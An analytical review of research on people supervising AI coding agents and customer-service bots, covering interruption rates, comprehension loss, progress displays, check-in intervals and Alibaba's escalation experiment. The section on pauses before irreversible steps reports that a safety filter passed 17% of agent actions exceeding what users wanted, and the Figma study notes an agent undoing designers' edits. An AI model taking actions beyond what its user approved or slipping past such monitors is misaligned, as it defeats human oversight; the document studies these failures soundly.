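Anthropic's usage data offer some support for adaptation. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that new users switched these approvals off in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the product 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.)

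Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. Fewer interruptions wouldn't prove that people were inattentive either. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

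*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. These results are less reassuring than Anthropic's, in which the agent asked more often than users interrupted.

The studies cover different users and periods and may have counted questions differently, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Even so, users can't rely on the agent to tell them when it needs help.

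In Baumann and colleagues' data, most corrections came after the agent finished a turn. Users rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. These sessions made up 41% of all sessions, and their monthly share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in later months.

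Frequent corrections did not prevent security problems in that code. An automatic checker found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code and 0.15 when they shared the work with the agent. The projects may also have differed in other ways, so delegation may not account for the whole difference.

Agents produce text faster than anyone can read it. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read, while the median turn lasts less than a minute. A few long turns may raise the average, but those turns also give the user the most to catch up on.

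Some users also ask the agent to do the checking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 programming sessions, in which developers relied on the agent for work such as understanding and validating code. This saves time, but the user may then learn about the code only from the agent that wrote it.

### When people watch, leave or join in

Logs show when someone interrupts an agent, but not whether they were watching beforehand. For *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 professional designers working with an agent in Figma, a design program. The designers completed a section of an existing website in 30 minutes and designed a new page in 40. The next day, the researchers showed them recordings and asked why they had acted as they did.

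| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of 255 turns |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70% |
| Did something else and ignored it | 69% |
| Edited or reused its work as it continued | 34% |
| Gave it new instructions | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. In 30% of turns they never watched the agent. Designers intervened only after watching the agent, so a designer who was busy elsewhere had no chance to notice a problem early.

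Designers paid the least attention to the agent when they cared more about their own work than about the agent's. Those who did not yet know what the agent could do often watched it from start to finish, but some did not correct its mistakes because they wanted to see how well it would manage.

Designers most often stepped in because quality had dropped or because they had an idea for a new task, each in 15% of turns. In 11%, the agent had misunderstood the request. Designers gave instructions when the change was easy to describe, and edited the design themselves when showing the agent was easier, as with small spacing adjustments. They tended to stop the agent altogether when they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task.

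Designers could take over part of a task and finish it while the agent worked on another part, or copy the agent's unfinished work and develop the copy separately. This depended on the agent recognising who had made each change. In an earlier trial with ten designers, the agent sometimes undid the designers' edits because it could not tell them from its own, and they stopped intervening while it worked.

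Son and colleagues did not measure the quality of the designs or compare their agent with another, so the study can't show which way of supervising works best. An agent's design work is also unusually easy to follow, because a misplaced button is visible on the screen, while a misunderstanding of a database may not be.

### What people understand after delegating

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people could continue work that an agent had largely done for them. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web version of noughts and crosses with unusual rules. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's code directly or a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

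The students did not know that a test would follow. They first answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the short extracts that the questions included. They then had 20 minutes to add another way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this part, so students who had used the agent had to continue without it.

The agent's users built more accurate games in less time but understood them much less. Their comprehension scores were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large difference by convention. They could review each change and read the agent's summaries, but this did not make up for not writing the code themselves.

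When the students had to extend their games, those who had used the agent did slightly better. This seems to be because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for how well each student's first version worked, those who had used the chatbot did better.

The adjusted result is less certain than the comprehension scores. The tool people used affected their first version, so the adjustment compares agent users with chatbot users who did unusually well without much help. Those chatbot users may have been more capable in ways the researchers' web programming quiz did not measure.

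Even so, the result suggests that good code can make up for a poor understanding of it. This would help less when a person takes over after the agent fails, because the agent may have left broken code that the person also understands poorly.

The experiment only partly tests the prediction that enough time removes the effect of having been away. All the students had the same 20 minutes, so it is unclear whether those who used the agent would have caught up in an afternoon. The agent's users had also been directing it throughout, not returning after an absence. The agent used GPT-4.1, and a newer model might produce clearer code or more code.

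Users of the agent who pasted in the task instructions or accepted changes automatically tended to understand less. But the researchers did not assign them to work this way, so less interested students may have both made less effort and learned less.

Passing tests is not a reliable sign that someone is ready to take over. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Performance matched understanding for eight of them. One of the other two had a solution that passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain it. The other's solution passed only 31 tests, though that developer explained it well.

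Evidence of this kind is scarce partly because researchers used to assume that people understood the code they had written. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reviewed 95 earlier experiments and found none that tested whether participants understood their own code.

### Evidence on lost skill

Balepur and colleagues tested understanding within about an hour of the work, so they did not measure lasting skill loss. A student who can't explain one program may still be as good a programmer as before. They cite earlier studies in which AI tools interfered with learning new skills, but that is different from losing skills a person already has.

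Their results do show how an agent could hide either problem. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better games. Among those who used the agent, this knowledge made little difference to the game but still strongly predicted how well they understood it. A manager who judged programmers only by their finished work might not notice that some could no longer do it alone.

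Users' expertise seems to matter most when the agent runs into trouble. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how much each user knew about the task. In sessions with errors, failed tests or other signs of trouble, experts reached a confirmed success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

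These figures probably exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a person could look like a novice because the session was going badly. Most of the difference in overall success was between novices and people with intermediate knowledge, so a moderate loss of skill might do less harm than the gap between novices and experts suggests.

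None of this shows that the experts' skill declined because they used agents. To find that out, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before and after months of delegation, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. The prediction that extra time cannot replace lost skill needs the same kind of test.

### Following an agent while doing other work

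A progress display could help a supervisor notice problems without watching constantly. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 30 people who solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two mistakes in each column. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so participants could lose many points by ignoring the agent.

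Sidekick is a small window that shows a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a colour. After each action, a second model compares screenshots to check whether the action worked. The colour changes from green to yellow, orange and then red as failed actions accumulate. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns, Sidekick replays the recent actions with a spoken summary while the agent waits.

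Participants worked in eight-minute sessions alone, with an agent that reported in an ordinary chat, with an agent that reported in the chat and on a small text display, or with Sidekick.

| | Alone | Chat | Chat and text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Spreadsheet errors | | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Sidekick roughly halved errors compared with chat and did not reduce arithmetic scores. Its advantage over chat in total score could be due to chance (p = 0.079). The text display did no better than chat. One participant said the text display's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". This suggests that a display that reassures people without checking anything can be worse than no display.

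It is unclear which part of Sidekick helped. Many participants praised the colours, but the window turns yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row. Two isolated wrong entries might not change its colour, so the replay may have mattered more. Some participants found the full system distracting.

The experiment provides little evidence about people who have been away for a long time, because participants switched between tasks about 12 or 13 times in eight minutes, or roughly every 40 seconds, whichever display they used. The spreadsheet was also simple enough for them to check by eye. They reported a lower workload with an agent than without one, but Sidekick did not lower it further.

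The experiment also can't test the prediction that long periods without problems make supervisors slower to notice a failure, because every column contained errors. Researchers could repeat it with an agent that makes its first mistake only after an hour of work.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for longer absences. The framework records each task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. The user can delegate by stating or changing the goal, adjust the task with a button or other control, or check its state. A returning user would see the current state immediately instead of piecing it together from old messages.

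Jin and colleagues' prototype, Orvlet, shows each task at the edge of the screen as a small label that fades after three seconds without activity. If the agent needs information, its question stays visible until the user reads or dismisses it. The researchers report no user study, so Calm Agent is a design proposal without evidence that it helps people return to tasks more easily.

Their examples are also simple. They include playing music, showing the time in two cities and comparing share prices. The state of each of these tasks fits on one line, which often isn't true of half-finished code. Jin and colleagues leave open how the system should choose between several tasks that need attention at once, which is the usual situation for someone supervising a group of agents.

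### Scheduled check-ins

A supervisor who checks an agent at set times doesn't have to watch it constantly, but each check interrupts the supervisor's own work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which developers needed 10–15 minutes to recover when interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes when interrupted during work on architecture or security.

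A simple calculation shows how this cost affects the best interval between checks. Suppose that each check costs c minutes, the agent goes wrong once every F minutes on average, and each minute before someone notices wastes one minute of work. With a check every T minutes, an error goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The cost per minute is therefore about

c/T + T/(2F),

which is lowest when T = √(2cF).

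If the supervisor loses 12 minutes to each check and the agent goes wrong once every five hours, the best interval between checks is about 85 minutes. If the supervisor is doing security work and loses 45 minutes per check, the best interval rises to about 2 hours 45 minutes. But if the agent keeps building on its mistake, so that each minute the mistake goes unnoticed wastes ten minutes, the best interval for a 12-minute check falls to 27 minutes.

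These numbers are illustrative, and the rule assumes that every check reveals the problem. None of the user studies described here compared different schedules. A check during a natural break in the supervisor's work would probably be less disruptive than one at a fixed time.

Watching an agent constantly catches more errors but can take as much time as doing the task. In the *ProSoftArena* trial, an expert's interventions greatly raised GPT-5's success rate on harder tasks. The expert stepped in 2.9 times per task and worked for a total of 47.5 seconds, not counting the time spent watching. People needed an average of only 83 seconds to do tasks of this level themselves, although that average covers all the programs in the benchmark and the trial used only one. Because the expert watched throughout, the trial doesn't show how well someone could step in after an absence.

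### Pauses before irreversible steps

A pause lets the supervisor think before the agent does something irreversible. But if an agent pauses too often, people may stop reading its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. Most of these requests may be reasonable, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But people who accept almost every request get used to approving, and a dangerous request looks much like the harmless ones before it.

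Pausing only before irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, would make requests far less frequent. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible, which would mean one pause in every 125 actions.

Identifying which actions to block is difficult. Anthropic built a filter that blocks risky actions, prompts the agent to find a safer way, and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In a test on Anthropic's own traffic, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

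These tests measured whether software can find risky actions, not whether people make good decisions when the software asks for one. A supervisor who has lost track of the task may approve a deletion as readily after a pause as before it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking supervisors to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or asking what evidence would change their mind. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether its supervisor notices.

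Unlike acceptance rates, planted errors would measure attention directly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the results to judge employees. They have not tested these measures on people supervising agents. People may resist the measures, since early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

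### Regular practice without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to address the loss of skill, as Bainbridge did for plant operators. They also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues indirectly supports this advice, because students who wrote their own code understood it better. The experiment doesn't show how much practice people need, or whether practice on one program helps them repair another.

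Employees may also be reluctant to practice working without the agent. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use, even though they reported understanding their code less well. If a company rewards its programmers only for the amount of work they finish, they will have little reason to work without the agent.

A company could test whether regular practice without an agent is worth the time. It could randomly choose half its programmers to work without one for a day a week, and after six months give everyone the same faulty code that an agent had left unfinished. If the programmers who had practised repaired more of it, the company could compare that benefit with the work lost on those days. The code should be new to everyone, so that familiarity with the project doesn't affect the results.

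## Whether people can repair a conversation the bot has failed

An employee who takes over from a bot has to deal with the customer's mood as well as the task. The best evidence on whether employees can still repair such a conversation comes from the Alibaba experiment in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The AI system dates from 2024 and handled only standard problems, so a current system would probably fail less often and in different places, though the way customers and workers react to a failure has probably changed less.

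### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers on Taobao into two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised the AI system while it dealt with standard problems, taking over when necessary, and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the system. The researchers used records from the two weeks before to compare how each group's results changed. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data involved standard problems.

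The workers were remote freelancers with about a year's experience on average, and they usually had about three chats open at once. Customers rated 17% of chats, on a scale from 1 to 5. After 43% of chats, the customer came back with the same problem within seven days. People handled nearly all of these chats from start to finish, so repeat contact was common even without the AI system.

The table shows how the results of workers with the AI system changed relative to those of the other group.

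| | Standard chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15% shorter | 2% shorter | 3% shorter |
| Average rating | 0.41 lower | 0.09 higher | No clear change |
| Repeat contact | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The durations for standard chats differ slightly from those in the paper. Wang and colleagues' model predicts the logarithm of duration, so a coefficient of b means that chats lasted e^b times as long. They read b itself as the percentage change, which is nearly right for small effects but misleading for large ones.

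The AI system may have left slightly more problems unsolved than people did, even though there was no clear change in repeat contact. For standard chats, the estimated increase in repeat contact was 2.3 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 5 points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

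### Results for each kind of escalation

To see what happened after a takeover, the researchers paired each of 11,069 chats that the AI system began with a chat that a worker in the other group handled alone. The chats in each pair were similar in the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's earlier performance. The table shows how the AI system's chats differed from their matches.

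| What started the escalation | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technical monitor | 4,879 | 21% longer | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| The emotional monitor | 954 | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The worker | 1,362 | 10% longer | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 48% shorter | −0.6 points | −0.858 |

The paper treats the coefficients as percentages, so it reports the two longest delays as 19.1% and 40.8%, and chats without an escalation as 64.6% shorter.

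Workers repaired technical failures well. Customers rated these chats the same as chats that a person handled throughout, with a margin of error of less than 0.2 points, and returned about as often. But these chats took longer, and starting with the AI system may not have saved workers much effort. After taking over, workers still needed an average of 5.5 rounds of messages, compared with 7.2 for a typical chat in the whole experiment.

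Emotional escalations went much worse. If about 43% of customers would have returned anyway, a six-point increase means roughly one extra customer returned for every seven who would have anyway. The customers also spent 50% longer in the chat.

When workers started the escalation themselves, repeat contact fell, but the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). Ratings fell less than after emotional escalations, but only a few hundred customers in each comparison gave a rating, and the 0.4 gap between the two estimates could be due to chance (p is about 0.11 if the estimates are independent). The 9.2-point difference in repeat contact between the two kinds of escalation is much clearer.

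Across all four groups, ratings were about 0.45 lower than in the matched chats. Chats that nobody took over account for about 0.30 of this, so better rescues would not have prevented most of the fall. These chats probably went better than average, since no monitor or worker had found a reason to step in. Customers still rated them almost as badly as emotional escalations, perhaps because of the AI system's manner.

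### Workers' effort after a takeover

Wang and colleagues also measured what workers did after taking over. They used a language model to score the content of the workers' messages, and 92–95% of its labels matched those of human annotators in samples of 500 chats.

| After the takeover | Technical | Started by worker | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's messages | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Rounds handled by the worker | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
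| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

After emotional escalations, workers sent about one fewer message, offered weaker solutions and were less likely to explain or follow up without being asked. They were no less empathetic.

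The researchers' explanation is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have come to believe their actions make no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to reverse a bad experience, so they put in less effort.

This is plausible, but the study did not measure what workers believed. They may have asked fewer questions because the AI system had already asked the same ones. Some customers may have been angry because company rules did not allow what they wanted, and those rules would also have left workers with fewer solutions to offer. The table compares simple averages and does not adjust for such differences.

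Workers' smaller share of the conversation, which the paper also cites as a sign of low effort, mostly reflects how late they took over. Dividing the averages suggests that the AI system completed about seven rounds before an emotional escalation and three before a technical one. The number of rounds workers then handled differed by only 6%. A drop in effort this small seems insufficient to explain most of the fall in ratings.

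Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid workers by volume for standard chats, without the quality multiplier it applied to pay for other chats. This applied to both groups, so pay alone can't explain why chats with the AI system did worse. But it gave workers little financial reason to persist with an angry customer while two others were waiting.

### Whether earlier intervention would help

Wang and colleagues conclude that timing is central, because technical escalations and those started by workers came earlier and went better than emotional ones. But Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI system, not when or why a chat escalated, so the late escalations may have involved harder problems.

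Matching can't remove this difference because it uses only what was known when the chat began. Suppose that 10 of every 100 customers have a problem nobody can solve. They start calmly, become angry and give a rating of 1, while the other 90 give a 4. If the AI system escalates the ten angry customers, their average rating is 1. Customers in the other group who began just as calmly average 3.7, because most of them have problems that employees can solve. Escalation would appear to lower ratings by 2.7 points even if an employee could not have done any better from the start.

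The first messages partly support the researchers' account. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), customers whose chats later triggered the emotional monitor began at 1.73, compared with 1.66 for those whose chats needed no escalation and 1.84 for those with technical escalations. The first group therefore did not arrive unusually angry. Something upset them during the chat, but it could have been the AI system's clumsy replies or an unwelcome answer that a person would also have had to give.

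Workers' own choices could also bias the comparison. They may have stepped into chats they thought they could save and left the hopeless ones for the monitor, which would make early intervention look better than it is. If they chose the most difficult chats, it would look worse than it is.

A company could settle this by randomising when chats are transferred. Whenever a monitor detected moderate risk, the system would either transfer the chat immediately or wait until the usual threshold, with equal probability. Researchers would then compare all the chats in both groups, including those that never needed a person. This would also show how many unnecessary takeovers it takes to prevent one angry customer. Until then, early intervention is a sensible policy, but the evidence for it is only suggestive.

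### How a failure affects customers

Some customers are reluctant to start with a bot. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) calls this "gatekeeper aversion", a dislike of any first stage that may fail and lead to a transfer. In online experiments that paid participants according to their choices, people used the chatbot less often than they would have if saving time had been their only goal.

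For example, if a bot takes two minutes and solves 60% of problems, while an employee takes five minutes, starting with the bot takes four minutes on average (2 + 0.4 × 5). Someone who dislikes the risk of a transfer may still prefer the employee. Telling people the average waiting time for the chatbot channel made them more willing to use it. A company that forces everyone to start with a bot will therefore transfer some customers who never wanted to use it and now have evidence to support that preference.

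*Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) found that people's feelings and their trust in a chatbot recovered after a failure if it completed the next task. In the study, 257 people used a prototype chatbot for a series of banking and insurance tasks. The chatbot failed to understand them in the first, second or third task, or not at all. How serious the task was made no difference to people's feelings or trust after the interaction.

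But the later the failure came, the less people trusted the chatbot overall. This is a problem for escalation because a failure is often the last thing the customer experiences before the transfer. An employee who then solves the problem may restore the customer's mood but not their trust in the bot, so the customer may ask for a person immediately next time. Følstad and colleagues did not test this, since no employee took over in their experiment. The participants also had none of their own money at stake, which may have made them more forgiving of the chatbot.

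Angry customers were less satisfied when the bot looked human, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021). It describes five studies, one of which analysed nearly 35,000 chats with a mobile phone company's bot. The researchers' explanation is that a humanlike bot leads people to expect more help than it can give. A bot with a human name and face could therefore leave the employee who takes over with a more disappointed customer.

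### Telling customers that people are involved

Some companies have employees answer through the bot, so the customer sees a single conversation partner. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot*, tested what happens when customers learn about these employees. Their field experiment included 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company in February 2019.

The bot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". Whenever it was less than 95% confident that it had recognised a request, it passed the message to an employee, who could approve its suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. The researchers randomly varied whether the bot mentioned its human colleagues at the start, when one stepped in, at both points or never.

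| When the bot mentioned employees | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
| At both points | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

Customers who knew about the employees from the start wrote longer and more natural sentences. A second experiment suggested that they wanted to make a good impression on whoever might be reading. The bot was worse at interpreting these sentences than short keywords, so it passed more of them on to employees. Employees sent 70% more replies when the bot mentioned them at both points than when it never mentioned them. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38–70%.

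The researchers attribute the extra work to the way customers wrote, but that seems to explain only part of it. When the bot didn't mention employees until they stepped in, customers' messages were hardly longer than with no disclosure, yet employees sent 38% more replies. Perhaps customers had more to say when they had just learned that a person was there.

The researchers read the chats and judged that the extra work did not solve more problems. Customers also expressed very slightly more negative feelings when the bot told them about the employees at the start. They may have been more willing to complain to a person, or less patient with the bot once they knew an employee was available.

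The drawback would probably be smaller with a current system, because language models understand full sentences much better than the 2019 bot did. There is also no need to hide the human staff to save effort when the customer has to know about them anyway. After an ordinary transfer, for example, the hotel employee has to correct the bot's promise and may have to ask the customer to trust a new promise.

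In the University of Auckland's *The burgeoning business of bots* (2023), the marketing researcher Laszlo Sajtos recommends that the bot announce the transfer and the employee acknowledge it. Customers then see the two as a team. This also gives the employee a natural opening, such as "I've read what you told our chatbot, and I can see that the refund failed."

### Convincing the customer that a person has arrived

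After a bot fails a customer, the customer may suspect that the next reply also comes from a bot. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. An AI tool suggested replies that the workers could send to customers. Workers with the tool answered 22% faster, and their messages contained more empathy, information and solutions.

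After a failed conversation with a bot, however, very fast replies made customers suspect they were still talking to one. Longer delays improved their mood. The slower replies may also have been better, so this does not prove that companies should make people wait. The employee can use the delay to read the handoff summary, as long as the customer knows someone is there. A quick reply that mentions a specific detail of the case might be just as effective at convincing customers that they have reached a person, but the experiment did not test this.

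According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the mood of customers who had complained before "barely improved" when workers had AI help. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* suggests a smaller gap between these customers and others. On a scale with a maximum of 2, the tool raised the final mood of customers with repeat complaints by an estimated 0.26 points, compared with 0.32 for the baseline group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

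The appendices also suggest why better messages might not be enough. For repeat complaints, AI help gave workers more information to pass on but did not lead them to propose more solutions. One customer kept getting the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new warehouse. The worker could explain the cause and offer credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". If the hotel customer returns after three days without the money, a kind and well-informed reply will not be enough either unless the employee can get the $180 paid.

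### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

A company can assign these conversations to specialists or share them among employees who also do other work. Alibaba's experiment tested only the second arrangement, with workers who supervised the AI system and also handled other chats.

The AI system's main benefit was in those other chats, where ratings rose by 0.09. Wang and colleagues suggest that it freed some of the workers' attention. On average, workers with the system switched away from each of these chats 0.15 fewer times and spent six fewer seconds away, compared with a typical total of about 213 seconds.

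The improvement in ratings comes from a randomised comparison, so it is more reliable than the explanation for it. Standard chats made up about 6% of the total, and the AI system completed about a third of those without help, or about 2% of all chats. That seems too few to make much difference to anyone's attention.

This small share also explains why ratings did not fall overall. A gain of 0.09 on 94% of chats outweighs a loss of 0.41 on 6%. If both effects stayed the same, the overall effect on ratings would become negative once the AI system handled more than about 18% of chats. In practice both effects would change, especially with a better system, but Alibaba's neutral overall result is not evidence that a company could give such a system most of its chats without lowering ratings.

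Specialists might notice trouble earlier because they would not be handling their own chats while supervising. But they would lose practice with ordinary cases, as in Bainbridge's account of plant operators, and would spend their days with customers the AI system had already frustrated. Lu told the Tuck School of Business that specialists would need extra training, incentives and recognition. The experiment did not include a group that worked this way, so it can't show whether specialists would rescue more chats or how soon they would burn out.

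Mixed roles can also worsen employees' mood. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied workers at a meal delivery company that introduced AI for its chats. Mood improved among those who worked only in chat, especially those who were new or had been performing poorly. Workers who also used other channels felt worse. The researchers think AI assistance in chat changed what these workers compared their other tasks with. Someone who moves between easy supervision and difficult calls might react similarly, though this is a guess.

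### Employees left with the difficult cases

Even without specialists, a bot that solves the easy problems leaves people with a harder mix. At Alibaba, 73% of the chats that the AI system completed alone concerned payments, and only 3% concerned problems after a sale, such as returns. Among technical escalations, 41% concerned payments and 20% concerned problems after a sale. Customers' first messages were also longer in those escalations, averaging 13 words instead of 8.

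There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on what this does to employees over time. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), a study of a power grid's call centre, notes that earlier research focused mostly on customers and companies and less on employees. The Alibaba experiment lasted 17 days, too short to reveal exhaustion or resignations.

The effect on workload is easier to estimate. Suppose a service gets 100 chats. An employee needs 5 minutes for each of the 80 easy ones and 15 minutes for each of the 20 difficult ones. A bot then solves 50 of the easy ones.

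| | Before the bot | After the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Chats for employees | 100 | 50 |
| Share that are difficult | 20% | 40% |
| Average time per chat | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total employee time | 700 minutes | 450 minutes |

The bot halves the number of chats employees handle but reduces their work by only 36%. A company that cut its staff by half would leave each remaining employee with 29% more work. The calculation assumes that difficult chats take no longer than before. If the bot tries them first and fails, the employee has to reconstruct what it did and may have to calm the customer.

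A productivity target based on the old average would become unfair for the same reason. An employee working without breaks could finish 8.6 chats an hour before the bot was introduced and 6.7 afterwards. At a fixed rate per chat, which Alibaba paid for standard chats, hourly pay would fall by 22% even though the work was harder. Employees could make up the loss only by hurrying, and a growing share of the chats they rushed would be ones the bot had already failed.
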